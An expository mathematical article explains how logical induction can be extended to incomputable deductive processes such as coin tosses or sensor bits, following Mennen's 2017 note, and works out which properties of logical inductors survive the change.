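# Extending logical induction to incomputable deductive processes

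## Logical induction and why it assumed computable deduction

Logical induction is a mathematical account of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to logical statements and improve them as proofs slowly reveal which statements are true. The original 2016 version covers a reasoner that learns only from proofs, not one that also observes coin flips or sensor readings.

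Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, introduced the framework at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. On 17 August 2017 Alex Mennen proposed a way to lift the restriction, in a note with the title "Logical Induction with incomputable sequences". LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI, carries the note in its archive, which rates it a one-minute read. It has four paragraphs. Mennen gives new definitions and an example with a sensor, but no proofs: the note says that a natural modification of the 2016 algorithm will do the job, and does not write the modification out. (Some listings credit the note to Alex Appel, who worked on related questions. The archive gives Mennen's name.)

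The 2016 paper illustrates two kinds of uncertainty with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows the program can still be unsure of the output for two reasons. The input may have come from a coin toss they did not see, in which case they have to look at the coin and use Bayes' theorem to update their beliefs. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and they have not done the calculation. This second kind is uncertainty about a logical fact, which they can resolve by thought alone.

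Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the digit. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1+1=2" logically implies that it is a 7, and the laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2.

Garrabrant and colleagues study uncertainty about the digit and leave out the coin. Near the end of their paper, they remark that little of their method is specific to logic. The basic statements could all be bits in a webcam image, or they could be a mix of webcam bits and arithmetic, in which case one reasoner would do both kinds of induction at once. They leave this idea to future work, but their own definitions are an obstacle to it.

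### Shares, worlds and traders

Logical induction treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices. A share of a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A market P is a sequence of price lists, one per day, and P_n(φ) is the price of φ on day n. If P_n(φ) is 0.75, the reasoner gives φ a probability of 75% on that day and will buy or sell shares of it at 75 cents.

A reasoner learns which sentences are true from a deductive process D, a growing sequence of finite sets of sentences in which D_n contains everything revealed by day n. In the paper's standard example, D_n is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that have a proof of at most n characters. A reasoner with access to this D knows the theorems with short proofs and has to guess about other sentences.

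A plausible world on day n is an assignment of true and false to all sentences that respects Boolean logic (the rules for "and", "or" and "not") and agrees with everything in D_n. Plausible worlds can be badly wrong about mathematics, because Boolean logic treats an equation as a single unit with no internal structure. Until D has produced "1+1=2", or something that settles it, there is a plausible world in which it is false. The reasoner only receives statements from D such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true", each of which rules out some worlds.

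A trader bets against the market by supplying a trading strategy for each day. The strategy is a formula rather than a fixed order. It takes the prices up to and including that day's and returns the number of shares to buy or sell. For example, if φ is cheaper than "not not φ" by some amount δ, a formula might buy δ shares of φ and sell δ shares of "not not φ". This formula doesn't depend on what φ means. The program that writes out each day's formula receives only the day number n as input, and the trader counts as efficiently computable if the program's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n. We can call such a trader a "price-only trader", because it uses only the day number and the price history and does not receive the output of D.

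The formulas must be continuous, meaning a small enough change in prices changes the order only slightly. To ensure this, the paper builds them from prices and rational numbers using addition, multiplication, maximum and a guarded form of division.

Traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices because the prices will in turn depend on the orders. Take a sentence χ that means "my price today is below 50 cents". At 49 cents χ is true, so a trader should buy, but at 50 cents it is false, so the trader should sell. If a trader could jump from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, it would trade at every price. A continuous trader has to change its order gradually, so at some price it neither buys nor sells.

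### Exploitation and the criterion

For each day and each world plausible on that day, a trader's holdings have a value, which is what its cash and shares would be worth if that world were the real one. The trader exploits the market if the set of these values, over all days and all their plausible worlds, has a lower bound but no upper bound. Roughly, this means the trader can win without limit while risking only a finite amount.

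The paper's example is a market that prices "1+1=2" at $0.50 every day, and a trader who buys one share every day. If D reveals the sentence on day 10, the trader's largest possible loss is the $4.50 it has spent by day 9, when its shares are worthless in the worst plausible world. From day 10, every plausible world values each share at $1, so the trader is $5 ahead on day 10 and $500 ahead on day 1,000.

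A trader can also profit from sentences that D never settles. Suppose D reveals "φ or ψ" but never proves either one. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total, and they are worth at least $10 in every remaining plausible world. The gain doesn't have to appear in all plausible worlds. A trader who accumulates an unlimited number of ever cheaper shares of some sentence, while spending at most a dollar in total, exploits the market as long as D never refutes the sentence.

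A market is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion relative to D, which requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits it. The criterion weakens an older test of rational belief, the Dutch book argument, under which a set of beliefs is irrational if it lets a bookmaker guarantee a profit. That test is too strict for a reasoner who cannot see all the consequences of what it knows, since a bookmaker who knows one more theorem can guarantee a profit by betting on it. The 2016 criterion allows finite losses and considers only bookmakers whose methods run in polynomial time.

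Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, in their sense of the term, there is a computable market that meets the logical induction criterion.

### How the algorithm works

The proof constructs the market outright. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and the authors offer it as a theoretical ideal.

The algorithm first gives each trader a budget of b dollars. On day n, it checks whether the trader's past trades would already have lost the whole budget in some world that was plausible at the time. If so, the trader makes no more trades. Otherwise, the algorithm shrinks the day's order as needed so that the trader cannot lose more than its budget in any world plausible on day n. For example, if the trader has 50 cents left in one such world and the order could lose a dollar there, the algorithm cuts the order by at least half. A trader that exploits the market has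 a finite worst loss, so a large enough budget never restricts its trades, and it still exploits the market.

The algorithm then pools the traders. A program can list all the efficiently computable ones by pairing every computer program with every polynomial time limit, and substituting an empty order whenever a program exceeds its limit or produces invalid output. On day k, the algorithm adds the kth trader to the pool, with one copy for every whole-number budget b, and scales each copy's orders down by a factor of 2^(k+b). These weights shrink fast enough that the pool's net loss never exceeds $2 in any plausible world. If any trader on the list exploits the market, the pool receives a fixed fraction of its unlimited winnings and loses at most $2 on the others, so the pool exploits the market too.

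The last step is to find prices at which the pool gains almost nothing. Take a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the pool would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. The pool's formulas are continuous, so the rule is too, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that the rule does not change. At those prices the pool buys only shares that cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot make money in any world. The algorithm searches through rational prices until it finds a set close enough that the pool's gain on day n is at most 1/2^n dollars in every world. The pool's total gain is then at most a dollar, so it does not exploit the market, and therefore no trader in it does either.

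D appears only in the budgeting. The search for prices guards against every world, plausible or not, and never consults D.

### Where computability enters

The assumption appears most plainly in the definition of D, which requires one program that prints D_n when given n. Theorems of arithmetic meet this requirement because a program can search for proofs. The record of an endless run of fair coin tosses fails it with probability one, because there are only countably many programs and each has zero probability of printing the whole record. The budgeting relies on the assumption directly, since the algorithm needs D_n to determine which worlds are plausible on day n.

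The definition of a market likewise requires one program to produce the price lists from the day number alone. Mennen's note does not mention this clause, but a reasoner who learns from a coin cannot satisfy it, because the prices have to depend on how the coin lands. Each computable market can settle on at most one sequence of outcomes, and there are only countably many such markets, so with probability one none of them settles on the coin's true sequence.

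Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues still defined both the market and the deductive process as computable sequences in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of logical induction that appeared in July 2017, just before Mennen wrote.

In deriving the criterion's consequences, the 2016 paper also fixes a background theory, the set of axioms whose theorems D reveals. It requires this theory to be computably enumerable, meaning that some program can list its members, in any order and at any speed. A theory that includes the result of every toss is computably enumerable only if the tosses are computable, because one could find the result of toss n by running the program until it lists that result.

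Mennen's note addresses the last dependence, which is in the paper's proofs rather than its definitions. Many of these proofs describe a trader that would exploit any market lacking some good property. To keep its risk finite, the trader must track which of its old bets D has already settled, so that it can free the money for new ones. A trader that receives only prices isn't given this information, but if D is computable, the trader can contain the program for D and run it.

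The trader may not have time to check whether D_n settles a bet, because D_n can take far longer to compute than the polynomial time the trader has on day n. The paper solves this with a function it calls "maybe open". On day n, the function spends n steps on each day m up to n, trying to verify that D_m settles the bet. If any attempt succeeds, the function reports the bet as settled. Otherwise, it reports the bet as possibly still open. The whole check takes about n² steps. A bet that D settles on day 100 may look open to the trader until day 1,000,000, but exploitation has no deadline, so the trader is only delayed. A general lemma in the paper's appendix, on traders that repeat a profitable investment, uses the same technique.

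A trader cannot compute the results of coin tosses, however long it waits. Its only evidence about past tosses is the prices, which may lag behind what D has revealed. According to Mennen's note, the 2016 framework needed a computable D because its traders had no access to what D had revealed. The note fixes this by giving the trader D_{n−1} as an input on day n.

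## Letting traders read what has been revealed

Mennen's note gives no example of what goes wrong when traders can't see what D has revealed, but one is easy to build. Suppose D reveals the result of one fair coin toss per day, and the market keeps each toss at 50 cents for 1,000 days after D reveals it, then moves to the correct price of $1 or $0. A trader who had seen the tosses could buy shares in the previous day's result every day for 50 cents each, and each share would be worth $1.

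A price-only trader can't do this. For 1,000 days, neither the day number nor the prices carry any information about the toss, so a bet on it is still a fair gamble, as it was before the coin landed. To exploit the market, a trader has to keep its losses finite, and a gambler who makes fair bets with finite losses has zero probability of unlimited winnings. There are only countably many efficiently computable traders, so with probability one none of them exploits this market by betting on the tosses, even if the lag is a million days.

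Price-only traders still constrain the market somewhat. For any single toss, there is a trader whose program contains the result and a late enough starting date. Garrabrant and colleagues use traders like this, with constants written into their programs, to prove that prices are logically consistent in the limit. The price of each toss must therefore reach the right value eventually. But no program contains the results of infinitely many random tosses, so the criterion doesn't limit how long each price takes to reach that value.

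### The new definition of a trader

Mennen changes what the trader's program receives. On day n, it gets the number n and the list of sentences in D_{n−1}. It has to output an ordinary trading strategy, exactly as the 2016 definition has it:

c + ξ₁φ₁ + … + ξ_kφ_k

Each φ is a sentence, and each ξ is the continuous formula for how many shares of it to buy or sell. The cash term c is minus the total cost of those shares at day-n prices, so the trader always trades at market prices. We can call this a "history-reading trader". For example, its program might search D_{n−1} for the result of yesterday's toss and write a formula for buying heads if it finds heads, or tails if it finds tails.

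A history-reading trader counts as efficiently computable if its program runs in time polynomial in n plus the total length of the sentences it receives. The 2016 limit, polynomial in n alone, would be too strict because D can reveal any finite amount in a day, so a trader might run out of time before it finished reading.

The new limit also lets traders run longer as D reveals more, which the note doesn't mention. In the standard example of Peano arithmetic, the number of theorems in D_n grows exponentially with n, so history-reading traders get exponential time. They can also ignore the list and act like price-only traders, so the revised criterion is considerably more demanding than the original in this case.

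A cruder repair would let every program look up any part of D at any time, whereas Mennen's traders can look up only what has already been revealed. The 2016 proof would still work, but traders could look up tomorrow's toss, so the market would have to price tosses correctly before they happened.

### Why only prices need continuity

A history-reading trader may react abruptly to D_{n−1}. For example, adding one sentence to D_{n−1} can change its order from buying a million shares to selling a million. Its trades must still vary continuously with prices.

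Prices and orders depend on each other, but the list of revealed sentences, D_{n−1}, is complete before the market sets its prices for day n, so they cannot change it. By the time the algorithm starts searching for prices, every trader has already read the list and written its formula. The search only requires each formula to be continuous in the prices.

Mennen compares the idea to a construction by Vadim Kosoy, which drops logic and works with an endless sequence of observations. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) considers gamblers who bet against a forecaster. A gambler's bet must vary continuously with the current forecast, but it can depend on past observations and forecasts in any measurable way, which is a weak technical restriction. Kosoy proves that for any countable collection of gamblers, there is a forecaster such that, whatever the observations, no gambler in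 the collection can win without limit while keeping its own losses finite.

This makes Mennen's claim very plausible but doesn't settle it. As Mennen points out, Kosoy's construction sets aside both computability and the prediction of theorems. The proof shows that a suitable forecaster exists but doesn't give a program for it.

### Changes to the algorithm

Working through the 2016 construction step by step, we find that little has to change.

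To generate the traders' orders for day n, the algorithm now runs each program with n and D_{n−1} as inputs, and evaluates the program's polynomial time limit at n plus the length of D_{n−1}.

The original algorithm ran its program for D during budgeting. To find out whether a trader could have overspent, the algorithm goes through every way of assigning true and false to the sentences in the trader's orders and discards those that conflict with what D has revealed. There are finitely many assignments and finitely many revealed sentences, so an algorithm that has the sets D_1, …, D_{n−1} on record can do this check without a program for D. It needs all of these sets, not just the latest, because it also checks the trader's position on earlier days, when D had revealed less and so ruled out fewer assignments.

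The weights in the pool and the search for prices stay as they were.

The result is one computable function that takes the record up to day n−1 and returns the price list for day n. It replaces the 2016 market, whose prices had to be computable from the day number alone. If D reports coin tosses, anyone with a record of the tosses so far can compute today's prices, but the whole sequence of prices is computable only given D.

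The new version is also more uniform, because the same function works for every deductive process D, computable or not. The 2016 construction builds a separate market for each deductive process, with the program for that process inside it.

No history-reading trader exploits these prices. For any fixed D, such a trader is a fixed sequence of trading strategies, one per day. Garrabrant and colleagues' lemmas about budgeting and price-setting hold for any such sequence, even an incomputable one. The inequalities in those lemmas require that D never withdraw a sentence, but not that D be computable. Computability is needed only to show that the algorithm can do the budgeting, which the record now makes possible.

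### Which day's revelations count

In the note, Mennen says to modify the definition of exploitation "in the natural way" but doesn't specify which of D's sets determines the plausible worlds on day n.

In the 2016 construction, the answer is D_n, which the algorithm already has when it sets that day's prices. This is consistent, but it's awkward for coin tosses because if D_n contains the result of toss n, the day-n price of that toss is not a forecast.

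We can instead have the market set its day-n prices using only D_{n−1}, which is also what the traders have. We must then also judge net worth on day n by worlds that agree with D_{n−1}. Formally, this applies the 2016 definition to the delayed process E_n = D_{n−1}, with E_1 empty, and E replaces D everywhere in the construction. Kosoy uses the same timing, valuing a gambler's bets over all the observation sequences that were still possible when the gambler placed the latest bet.

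If prices are based on D_{n−1} but net worth is judged using D_n, a lucky guess counts as a safe investment. Suppose a trader pays 50 cents for "toss n lands heads" before the toss, and the coin then lands heads. D_n rules out every world with tails, so by this accounting the trader has made 50 cents without any risk.

With this mismatch, no rule for setting prices from past records is safe for every D. The proof uses a "heads buyer" who buys 4^n shares of heads on day n. If the coin lands heads every day from some point on, each purchase then counts as an immediate gain, and the heads buyer makes unlimited profits unless the price of the next heads climbs towards a dollar extremely fast. To prevent unlimited profits, the price must come within 1/2^(n+1) dollars of a dollar on some day n.

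In a different D, the coin lands heads until the price on some day n is within 1/2^(n+1) of a dollar, lands tails once, and then repeats this pattern. A "heads seller" sells one share of heads whenever the price is that close to a dollar. It sells less when the price is further away, and nothing at a distance of 1/2^n or more. When the coin lands heads, the seller loses at most 1/2^n dollars, which adds up to no more than a dollar over all days. Each tails earns it at least 75 cents, and there are infinitely many tails. So every pricing rule loses without limit to the heads buyer on one record or to the heads seller on another.

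Judging traders by D_{n−1} removes the problem. On day n, today's toss still lands tails in some plausible world, where the heads buyer loses its entire stake. At 50 cents a share, that stake is about three times everything it has won so far. Its worst-case loss therefore grows without limit even during an unbroken run of heads, so it doesn't exploit the market.

### A reasoner with a sensor

Mennen's example is a sensor that produces a stream of bits. We add a new symbol S to the language, so that S(n) is true exactly when the nth bit is 1. The background theory must be able to express arithmetic so that the language can write the number n. On day n, D outputs S(n) if the bit is 1 and ¬S(n) if it is 0. D can also output consequences of the bits so far and keep listing theorems of arithmetic. The market then prices sentences about the sensor, about numbers, and about both, such as "bit 500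 is 1 if and only if the 500th digit of π is odd".

In a footnote, Garrabrant and colleagues mention the similar idea of giving a logical inductor access to randomness by adding one random bit to the market each day, but they put the topic outside the scope of their paper.

Mennen also allows D to reveal a growing batch of the sensor's bits each day, instead of just one. Given an increasing function f, D reveals the truth values of S(f(n)) up to S(f(n+1)−1) on day n. If f(n) = n², for example, D reveals bits 9 to 15 on day 3 and bits 16 to 24 on day 4.

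D may well be incomputable, but a program that has the bits can compute everything else in it. Mennen therefore suggests giving traders only the bits that D has processed by day n−1, rather than every sentence that D has produced. This also removes the side effect of the new time limit, because with one bit a day the input is only n−1 bits long, so the traders again run in time polynomial in n. They may not have time to compute all of D_{n−1} from the bits, but they can use the "maybe open" method from the 2016 paper, running the program for D on the bits they have.

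### Prices must catch up with the sensor

We can prove one consequence of the new definition in full. Let R_n be whichever of S(n) and ¬S(n) is true. D reveals R_n on day n, so the market and the traders first have it on day n+1. Then in any market that meets the revised criterion, the price of the latest revealed bit, P_n(R_{n−1}), approaches 1 as n grows.

Consider a trader that reads D_{n−1}, finds yesterday's bit R_{n−1}, and writes a formula for buying it when it is cheap. If p is the day-n price of R_{n−1}, the formula buys

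min(1, max(0, 20 × (0.95 − p)))

shares. This is a full share at any price up to 90 cents, nothing at 95 cents or more, and a fraction in between. (A trader that stopped abruptly at 90 cents would break the continuity rule.) The program only has to search a list and write down a short formula, so the trader is efficiently computable in the new sense. It isn't a price-only trader, because the formula has to name the correct one of S(n−1) and ¬S(n−1).

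Every world plausible on day n agrees with D_{n−1}, which contains R_{n−1}. The shares are therefore worth $1 each in all plausible worlds from the moment the trader buys them. Buying x shares at price p gains x(1−p) ≥ 0 dollars, so the trader's net worth never falls below zero in any plausible world.

On every day when yesterday's bit costs less than 90 cents, the trader buys a full share and gains at least 10 cents. If there were infinitely many such days, its net worth would grow without limit and it would exploit the market. The criterion rules this out, so there can be only finitely many such days. The market with the 1,000-day lag fails the criterion because it would lose 50 cents a day to this trader.

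The same argument works for thresholds other than 90 cents. For any small rational number ε > 0, a similar trader buys a full share at prices up to 1−ε, then buys less as the price rises, stopping at 1−ε/2. It gains at least ε on each full share, so the price of the latest revealed bit must eventually stay above 1−ε. This holds for every ε, so the price approaches 1. Similarly, a trader that sells whichever of the two sentences is false forces that sentence's price towards zero.

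The argument also covers everything D reveals, including bits that a sensor delivers in batches. A trader that receives the full list has enough time to write a buying formula for every sentence in D_{n−1}, and it takes no risk on any of them. So from some day on, every sentence that D had revealed by the previous day costs more than 90 cents.

We can't tell from the criterion when that day comes, but for the modified algorithm we can bound the number of days on which yesterday's bit is priced below 90 cents. Suppose the trader is kth on the algorithm's list. It never risks a loss, so the budgeting doesn't change any of its copies, and their weights add up to 1/2^k. The pool can gain at most $1, and the other traders can lose at most $2, so our trader can gain at most 3 × 2^k dollars after it joins. It gains at least 10 cents each time the price is below 90 cents, so this can happen on at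 most 30 × 2^k days. Even for the 20th trader on the list, the bound is about 31 million days.

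## Which properties of logical inductors survive

Garrabrant and colleagues derive about fifty theorems from the original criterion. Mennen claims only that a modified algorithm can meet the revised criterion, and doesn't discuss which of these theorems still hold. We can work this out from their proofs.

The proofs of a few of these theorems each describe a trader that would exploit any market lacking the property in question, and most of the other theorems follow from these. History-reading traders can do anything that price-only traders can, so the revised criterion still excludes every market that a price-only trader exploits. A theorem may fail to carry over only where a trader runs a program for D, or where the theorem itself assumes a computable theory. Throughout, "provable" now has to mean "implied by the full record", which is everything D ever reveals, including the sensor's bits.

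### Convergence, coherence and non-dogmatism

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. Suppose instead that the price of φ keeps dropping below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader with φ written into its program can start buying when the price falls past 45 cents and start selling when it rises past 55, always holding between zero and one share. It makes at least 10 cents per cycle and is never more than 50 cents down. These bounds hold in every world, plausible or not, so the proof doesn't use D.

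The limiting prices are also coherent: they form a probability distribution over the worlds that agree with the full record. For example, if D reveals φ, the limiting price of φ must be $1. Otherwise, a trader with φ and a late enough starting day written into its program could buy a share every day at a guaranteed profit, just as with a single coin toss. The remaining case is the addition rule for two sentences that cannot both be true. If the limiting prices broke this rule, a trader with both sentences and a starting day written into its program could profit in the same way.

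Non-dogmatism means that a sentence the full record never refutes has a limiting price above zero, and a sentence it never proves has a limiting price below $1. If the price of an unrefuted sentence φ fell to zero, a trader could exploit the market while spending at most a dollar, by buying one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, and so on. Again, the trader's program needs to contain only one sentence, φ.

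If a sensor only ever produces 1s, D reveals S(1), S(2) and so on, but these sentences never imply "every bit is 1", because first-order arithmetic cannot rule out extra "non-standard" numbers at which S fails. The price of "every bit is 1" therefore converges to something strictly between zero and a dollar. Logical inductors over pure arithmetic have the same limitation. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm cannot approach certainty about every true generalization as it sees more examples.

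### Patterns in what D will reveal

Logical inductors learn patterns of provable sentences before D proves those sentences. If an efficient program writes out a sequence φ₁, φ₂, … of provable sentences, then P_n(φ_n) approaches 1, even if D takes until day 2^n to prove φ_n. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al.) calls this property provability induction.

The trader in the 2016 proof buys φ_n whenever its price is low, but never holds more than one share's worth of unsettled bets. It checks whether D has settled a bet by computing an earlier set D_m and searching through truth assignments to see whether D_m implies or refutes the sentence it bet on.

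A history-reading trader can look up D_m instead of computing it. The search through truth assignments can still be slow, so the trader keeps using the "maybe open" method.

Mennen's trader receives only D_{n−1}, which contains all the earlier sets but doesn't show which sentences were in each. If the trader searches all of D_{n−1} each day, the set may grow so fast that no search ever finishes. The trader needs to return to the same fixed set until it has enough time to search it. The simplest fix is to mark each sentence with the day on which D revealed it. The modified algorithm already records these dates, and the proof that no trader exploits it doesn't change. In Mennen's sensor example the bits are numbered, so traders can work out the dates without the marks.

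The dates matter even more for a lemma about repeated investments, which much of the 2016 paper depends on. The lemma is that no efficient method can keep finding investments that guarantee some fixed rate of return. The trader in its proof must check when each investment has matured, so it recomputes D and the market's past prices. A trader can no longer compute those prices from the day number alone, but it can compute them from the dated record if the market is a computable function of that record. With these two changes, the proof still works. The lemma then again implies both provability induction and the theorem that the prices of mutually exclusive and exhaustive sentences come to add up to a dollar.

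The restated theorem covers more than the original because the full record includes the sensor's bits. Suppose that bit n is 1 exactly when n is prime. The market is not given this rule, but an efficient program can write S(n) for each prime n and ¬S(n) for every other n, and the full record implies all of these sentences. The day-n price of the correct sentence about bit n therefore approaches a dollar as n grows, even though the bit arrives after that price is set.

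The sequence of sentences can also depend on bits already seen. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and let φ_n be the sentence that its output on the first n−1 sensor bits is 0, 1 or 2. A history-reading program can generate φ_n quickly, and D can eventually prove it by running the slow program. The probability that the market assigns to φ_n on day n therefore approaches 1 as n grows.

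### A fair coin

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that when a sequence of sentences has no learnable pattern, prices approach the frequency of true sentences. If one in ten sentences is true, and no efficient rule can pick out a subsequence with a different frequency, then P_n(φ_n) approaches 10%. They observe that the results of a real coin would satisfy this condition with probability 1, although their assumptions exclude real coins.

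With the revised criterion we can prove the result for a real coin directly. Let S(n) mean that toss n lands heads, with the same timing as for the sensor's bits. Write p_n for P_n(S(n)), the forecast for toss n. Fix a small rational number ε > 0, and consider a trader that buys

x_n = min(1, max(0, (2/ε) × (0.5 − ε/2 − p_n)))

shares of S(n) on day n. This is a full share at any price up to 0.5 − ε, and nothing from 0.5 − ε/2 upwards.

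Let t_n be 1 if toss n lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The trader's profit on the toss is x_n(t_n − p_n), which we can split into two parts:

x_n(t_n − 0.5) + x_n(0.5 − p_n).

The first part is luck, and its expected value is zero because the price depends only on earlier tosses. The second part is the trader's edge, which is at least ε for a full share and at least εx_n/2 in general.

If the price is below 0.5 − ε on infinitely many days, the trader's total purchases X_n = x_1 + … + x_n grow without limit. By the strong law of large numbers, in the version for bets that depend on earlier results, the trader's total luck divided by X_n then tends to zero with probability 1. Its total edge is at least εX_n/2, so its profits tend to infinity. A sequence that tends to infinity has a lowest point, so the trader's past losses are bounded, and today's unsettled toss can cost it at most another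 50 cents. The trader therefore exploits the market with probability 1.

A market that meets the criterion therefore has zero probability of pricing heads below 0.5 − ε on infinitely many days. A trader that sells heads when its price is too high gives the same result for prices above 0.5 + ε. There are countably many rational values of ε, so with probability 1 the price of heads on the next toss converges to 0.5.

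For example, suppose the market always prices heads at 45 cents. After 100 tosses, the trader's expected profit is $5 with a standard deviation of $5, so it may well be losing. After 10,000 tosses, its expected profit is $500 with a standard deviation of $50. No limit set in advance is certain to cover its losses, but the chance that it is ever $25 down is less than 1 in 20,000. The algorithm doesn't need to be given a limit, because it runs a copy of the trader with every whole-number budget.

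On some possible records, the price doesn't approach 50 cents. If the coin lands heads forever, for example, provability induction requires the price of heads to approach a dollar. Such records have total probability zero, so the two results are consistent.

This trader never reads D, and it has only one open bet at a time because each toss is settled by the next day. Reading D does help when each toss depends on the one before. Suppose each toss has a 75% chance of matching the previous one. A trader that reads yesterday's result can buy a bet on a repeat whenever it costs less than 75 cents by some margin. By the same proof, the price of that bet approaches 75 cents with probability 1.

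### Calibration and unbiasedness

A forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of the sentences it prices near 80 cents turn out to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is calibrated on any efficiently computable sequence of sentences that D eventually settles, as long as the frequency of truth converges. If it doesn't converge, the frequency is only guaranteed to return to the right range infinitely often. They derive this from a theorem on unbiasedness, whose proof uses the lemma on repeated investments. The dated record should therefore be enough to preserve both calibration and unbiasedness.

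They illustrate the case without convergence with runs of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on sentences, where a single unpredictable digit of π decides every sentence in a run. A sensor could produce the same effect by tossing a coin once per run and withholding the bits until the run ended. A market that priced every bit at 50 cents would be doing as well as it could, but the sensor's bits so far would be mostly 1s after some runs and mostly 0s after others.

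If feedback is prompt, the bias must disappear permanently. The 2016 version of this result requires that the outcomes of earlier bets can be computed efficiently before the next bet is made. No program can compute the outcome of a coin toss, but a trader that reads the history can look it up. For a sensor that reports one bit a day, we can prove the result directly, without assuming that the bits are random.

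Choose a weight w_n between 0 and 1 for each day, using any efficient rule that depends on past bits and varies continuously with prices. For example, the rule might pick out days when the price is near 80 cents. The weights must add up to infinity. A trader starts with $1, and when its wealth is V it buys δw_nV shares of S(n), where δ is a small constant. The bit then multiplies its wealth by

1 + δw_n(t_n − p_n).

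The trader must read D to know its wealth. That wealth is always positive, so the trader never risks more than its first dollar. Suppose the weighted average of t_n − p_n is at least ε infinitely often, and set δ = ε/2. Since ln(1+x) ≥ x − x² for x between −½ and ½, the logarithm of the trader's wealth at those times is at least ε²/4 times the total weight so far. Its wealth has no upper bound, so the trader exploits the market. For example, if prices are 10 cents too low on average over 2,000 full-weight days, a trader with δ = 0.05 multiplies its money at least 148-fold.

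The criterion therefore keeps prices from staying too low on average, and a trader that sells in the same way keeps them from staying too high. The weighted average of the market's errors tends to zero on every possible record.

### Predicting bits and adding axioms

The universal semimeasure is an incomputable ideal predictor that mixes all computable hypotheses about a sequence of bits, giving more weight to simpler ones. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices of a logical inductor dominate it, meaning that for some constant C > 0, the limiting price of every finite string of bits is at least C times the probability the semimeasure gives it.

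That theorem concerns symbols that do not appear in the theory, and it is false for the sensor's bits. If the record begins 1, 0, 1, the limiting price of "the first three bits are 0, 1, 1" is zero, but the semimeasure gives that string a positive probability. The theorem should still hold for other symbols, as long as they never appear in D's output. For the sensor, we need a statement about the prices of bits before D outputs them.

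One such statement compares the market with efficient forecasters. Let q_n be a forecaster's probability for bit n, which it computes from the earlier bits in polynomial time. A trader with wealth V can buy ½V(q_n − p_n) shares of S(n), or sell if this number is negative. The same inequality for logarithms shows that bit n raises the logarithm of its wealth by at least

¼[(p_n − t_n)² − (q_n − t_n)²].

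The criterion puts an upper bound on the trader's wealth, so on every record the market's total squared error exceeds the forecaster's by at most a constant. This constant depends on the forecaster but doesn't grow with time.

We cannot extend this to all computable forecasters. The market is a computable function of past bits, so a program can run it and output 1 whenever the next bit's price is below 50 cents, and 0 otherwise. The market's squared error on this sequence is at least 0.25 every day. A slower forecaster that computes the sequence has no error, and the universal semimeasure eventually predicts it too. The original theorem avoids this problem because it uses limiting prices, which allow unlimited computation time.

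Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a sentence ψ gives a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added. A bet on φ at the conditional price is equivalent to buying "φ and ψ" and selling enough ψ to cover the cost, which cancels the bet if ψ is false. This translation doesn't require a computable D. By non-dogmatism, the price of ψ also has a positive limit unless the full record refutes ψ, so the theorem for one new axiom should survive.

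The theorem on conditioning in *Logical Induction* also covers an endless sequence of new axioms, with the market on day n conditioned on the first n of them, but the sequence must be efficiently computable. The theorem therefore does not apply to a market for pure arithmetic that is conditioned on each toss of a random coin. Its proof also uses the fact that the limiting price of all the axioms together is positive. For a fair coin this price is zero with probability 1, because only countably many infinite records of tosses can have a positive price.

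Conditional prices therefore become ratios of tiny numbers. A particular record of 100 tosses has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and the criterion doesn't require the market's errors to shrink that fast. The 2016 algorithm also prices a sentence at zero until some trader's order mentions it, and by the paper's convention, conditioning on a sentence with price zero gives every sentence a probability of 1. Mennen's approach avoids these ratios because D reveals each toss as a separate sentence, which the market prices close to a dollar.

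### Beliefs about the market's own prices

Logical inductors also have accurate beliefs about their own prices. The 2016 market is a computer program, so a sentence such as "the price of φ on day 50 is between 60 and 70 cents" is a claim about a computation and can be written in arithmetic. With a sensor, the price on day 50 also depends on the first 49 bits. On day 10 most of those bits are unknown, so a belief about the day-50 price is partly a belief about the outside world.

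The language can express such beliefs only if it can describe the record from which the market computes its prices. Mennen's symbol S is enough if D is computable from the bits, because "the price on day 50" can then mean the output of the market's program on S(1), …, S(49). If D passes on arbitrary sentences from outside, we would have to add a symbol for "D had revealed this sentence by day m", and D would have to reveal those facts too.

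With this addition, we can recover a basic form of introspection. Let ψ_n be the sentence "the price of φ_n on day n is between 60 and 70 cents". A trader can use the current day's prices in its formula, so it can buy ψ_n only when the price of φ_n is safely inside that range and the price of ψ_n is low. Every sentence it buys is then true. D has revealed all the bits by day n, so it eventually proves ψ_n by running the market's program on them. As before, the trader reads D to keep its unsettled bets below one share, and it exploits any market that keeps underpricing such sentences.

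The 2016 self-trust theorems relate the market's current prices to its later ones. In one, the price of φ_n on day n approaches the market's expectation, on day n, of the price on some later day. In another, roughly, the market gives φ a probability of at least 95% conditional on its later price for φ being above 95 cents. For a fair coin, the first theorem should mean that the price of toss 2n on day n is 50 cents, because the market expects the later price to be near $1 or near zero with equal probability. This case does not arise in the original theorem, where the later price is a fixed number that the market has not yet had time to compute.

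The unseen bits don't seem to break the argument. If the market's expected later price for φ_n were higher than today's price, a trader could buy φ_n now and sell a claim that pays the later price. On the later day, introspection makes the two worth about the same, whatever the sensor has shown by then, so the trader can close both positions at a profit. The lemma on repeated investments would then rule out infinitely many such trades. This is only a sketch. Neither Mennen nor Garrabrant and colleagues prove self-trust for an incomputable D, and a full proof would have to handle expectations and the approximations in each step.

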